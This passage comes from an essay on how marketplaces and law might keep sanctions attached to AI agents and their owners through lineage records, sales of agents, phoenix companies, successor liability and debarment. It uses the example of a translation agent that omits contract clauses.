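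*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests recording an agent's lineage on a blockchain. When one agent creates another, the blockchain would permanently store the creator's address, so an enforcer could trace the new agent to the old one. The paper describes two systems that would use this record differently.

In the individualist system, each agent has its own persistent identity and answers mainly for its own conduct. An agent counts as new if it starts from default settings, carries over no memory or other stored data, and has its own keys. Its descent from an earlier agent may matter little. The translation seller's owner might meet this test by wiping the agent's memory and issuing new keys, even though the program would still drop clauses from its translations.

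In the relational system, an agent's identity consists of its connections with its creator, supervisor, organisation and peers. A new agent inherits its creator's reputation and cannot operate until others accept responsibility for it. If an agent causes harm, its supervisor may face closer monitoring, its peers may go on probation, and later agents from the same lineage may receive extra scrutiny. Anyone who wanted to relaunch the translation program would have to find an organisation willing to share these risks. That makes evasion much harder than under the individualist test, but peers may suffer for a fault they could not have detected.

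Both systems depend on an honest first entry. A blockchain can stop a developer from deleting the record of an agent's origin, but not from copying the program to another computer and registering it as original work. An enforcer could look for suspicious similarities between programs, but it would also find them among honest competitors, because many unrelated firms build on the same open models.

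Lineage rules could be especially unfair to an owner who repairs a faulty agent. If the owner of the translation seller removes the limit on file length, the suspension has achieved its purpose, and treating the altered program as the same agent would prolong the penalty needlessly. The marketplace could instead keep the suspension in place until the owner shows that the agent no longer omits clauses, for example by having it translate a set of long test contracts. The marketplace would then not need to decide whether the altered program is the same agent.

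A-corps avoid the threshold in another way. An A-corp would keep its debts when it replaced its model, just as an ordinary company keeps its debts when employees leave, so an alteration could not cancel a fine. But the program could move to a different A-corp and repeat its mistakes there. A-corps therefore preserve claims for money better than they keep dangerous programs out of use.

### An agent sold to a new owner

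Suppose the translation seller still owes a fine and has three weeks of its suspension left when its owner sells it. If both penalties follow the agent, the buyer is penalized for a violation someone else committed. If neither does, any owner can cancel the penalties by selling the agent, perhaps to a friend.

The fine and the suspension need different rules. The fine should stay with the old owner, who kept the gain from the missing clauses. The suspension prevents a faulty program from causing more harm, and a sale does not fix the fault, so the suspension should follow the agent until someone repairs the program. An innocent buyer could still lose three weeks of sales, but could negotiate a lower price if the suspension was public.

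*How to Count AIs* would make ownership of A-corps public and give a sale legal effect only once the parties had recorded it, as with land. If the register also listed unpaid fines and current suspensions, buyers could check for those, but not for violations that nobody had yet discovered. A seller who knew that a customer was about to complain could sell quickly and leave the buyer with the consequences. Buyers could protect themselves by holding back part of the price until the usual period for complaints had passed.

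In company law, a buyer who acquires a whole company also acquires its debts, because the company remains the debtor. Under American law, a buyer who takes only the company's assets is generally not liable for its debts. Courts make exceptions when the buyer agreed to assume the debts, the sale amounts to a merger, the new business merely continues the old one, or the parties used the sale to escape creditors. Lawyers call the buyer's responsibility in these cases successor liability. If these rules applied to A-corps, a buyer of the company would take on its fines, while a buyer of only its software usually would not. Under the exceptions, a friend who bought the software in a sham sale would still be liable.

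The analogy has limits. A court can decide whether one business continues another by comparing their owners, managers, staff and premises. An agent has no premises, and its nearest equivalent to staff may be a model that thousands of unrelated firms also use. Unlike the owner of a machine, the owner of an agent can also sell a copy and keep the original. The seller and buyer then have the same faulty program, and the suspension would have to apply to both. Creditors can ask a court to reverse some transfers that debtors make to put assets out of reach, but reversing the sale of a program achieves little if the buyer keeps a copy.

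*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* considers making identities non-transferable, so that nobody can separate an identity from its record by selling it. The main risk it addresses is a trade in credentials that certify their holder as human. Poor people might sell theirs to AI agents, which could use them to evade sanctions. In the translation marketplace, non-transferable identities would also stop a fraudster from buying a trusted seller's reputation.

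However, a buyer would have to register the program under a new identity, which would help a suspended agent escape its record unless a lineage entry linked the two identities. The rule would also hurt honest buyers, since someone who took over a well-run translation business would lose the reputation that made it worth buying.

The rule also would not prevent every transfer, since an owner could hand over the password or key, or sell the company that holds the identity. A-corps instead allow sales and make them public. That seems better for ordinary commerce because it preserves the value of a good record. A marketplace might still give less weight to ratings from before a sale.

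### An owner that dissolves and re-forms

Owner liability works only if the owner still exists when the fine is due. If the owner is a company, the people behind it can close it, leave the fine unpaid, and start another company with the same program. The new company is known as a phoenix company, and *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* compares cloning a sanctioned agent to this practice. The fine can't be collected because the old company has no money, and a ban on the old company doesn't cover the new one, which is legally a different owner.

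One remedy is to make the people behind the company pay. *How to Count AIs* would require every A-corp to have identifiable human owners. By default they would have limited liability, so they could lose only what they had invested. Courts can already hold owners personally liable if they give a company too little capital, mix its assets with their own or use it to conceal fraud. *How to Count AIs* urges courts to use this power readily against A-corps, because AI systems are opaque and new entities are easy to create.

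The article defends limited liability for other cases, arguing that it would encourage people to adopt A-corps and that owners cannot prevent every harm. But an A-corp with a small balance has little to lose, which is the same weakness Shavell identified in owners with few assets. Trading partners could refuse to deal with such an A-corp, but a pedestrian hit by an agent-controlled vehicle has no such choice. The article allows for unlimited liability if experience shows that owners are escaping too easily.

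*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* suggests requiring capital or insurance in advance. It bases this on the peculium of Roman law, a fund that slave owners let the people they enslaved use for business. The owner was liable only up to the value of the fund. A modern version would hold money in escrow for each agent, so that creditors could claim it even after the company that owned the agent had dissolved.

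Another remedy is to restrict the people who ran the old company. Idowu and colleagues describe an Australian case in which two waste-processing firms, Bingo Industries and Aussie Skips, agreed to raise their prices. The Federal Court fined Bingo AU$30 million and Aussie Skips AU$3.5 million. It also fined their former chief executives and banned them from managing corporations for five years. Such a ban applies to a person no matter how many companies they form. The translation marketplace could similarly refuse any owner whose managers had run a banned seller.

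Debarment from public contracts can extend to companies related to the one penalized. Idowu and colleagues report that the World Bank excluded L.S.D. Construction & Supplies for four and a half years over collusive and corrupt practices in a rural development project in the Philippines. The Bank can extend a debarment to a firm's successors and to its affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls or that are under the same control. A marketplace with similar rules could exclude both an existing sister company and a replacement that the owners formed after the ban.

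These rules could hurt people who had no part in the violation. A minority investor in the old company might put money into an honest new one and find it excluded. An employee who had objected to the missing clauses might leave to start a competitor, which could look like a successor because it uses the same model and has some of the same customers. The marketplace would need to determine who controls the new company and who gains from it, and let the company challenge the finding. Even a correct ban on a successor can harm its new employees and customers.

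Exclusion from an agent marketplace is also harder to enforce than debarment. Bidders for a large construction project must document their experience and finances, and the contracts are valuable enough to justify an investigation. A marketplace might admit thousands of owners who sell translations for a few dollars, and investigating one suspected successor could cost more than its total sales. A new construction firm also needs equipment, workers and references before it can replace a debarred company, whereas a new software company can run the old program on the day it opens.

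Tracing ownership does not help if the registered owner is only lending a name. *How to Count AIs* lists criminals switching identities among the objections to be answered, but does not answer it. The paper notes that an A-corp registered in Delaware might do business in Singapore, Germany and Brazil on the same day, and it calls for countries to recognise one another's registrations. To catch a banned owner who forms a new A-corp in another country, they would also have to share their records of bans.
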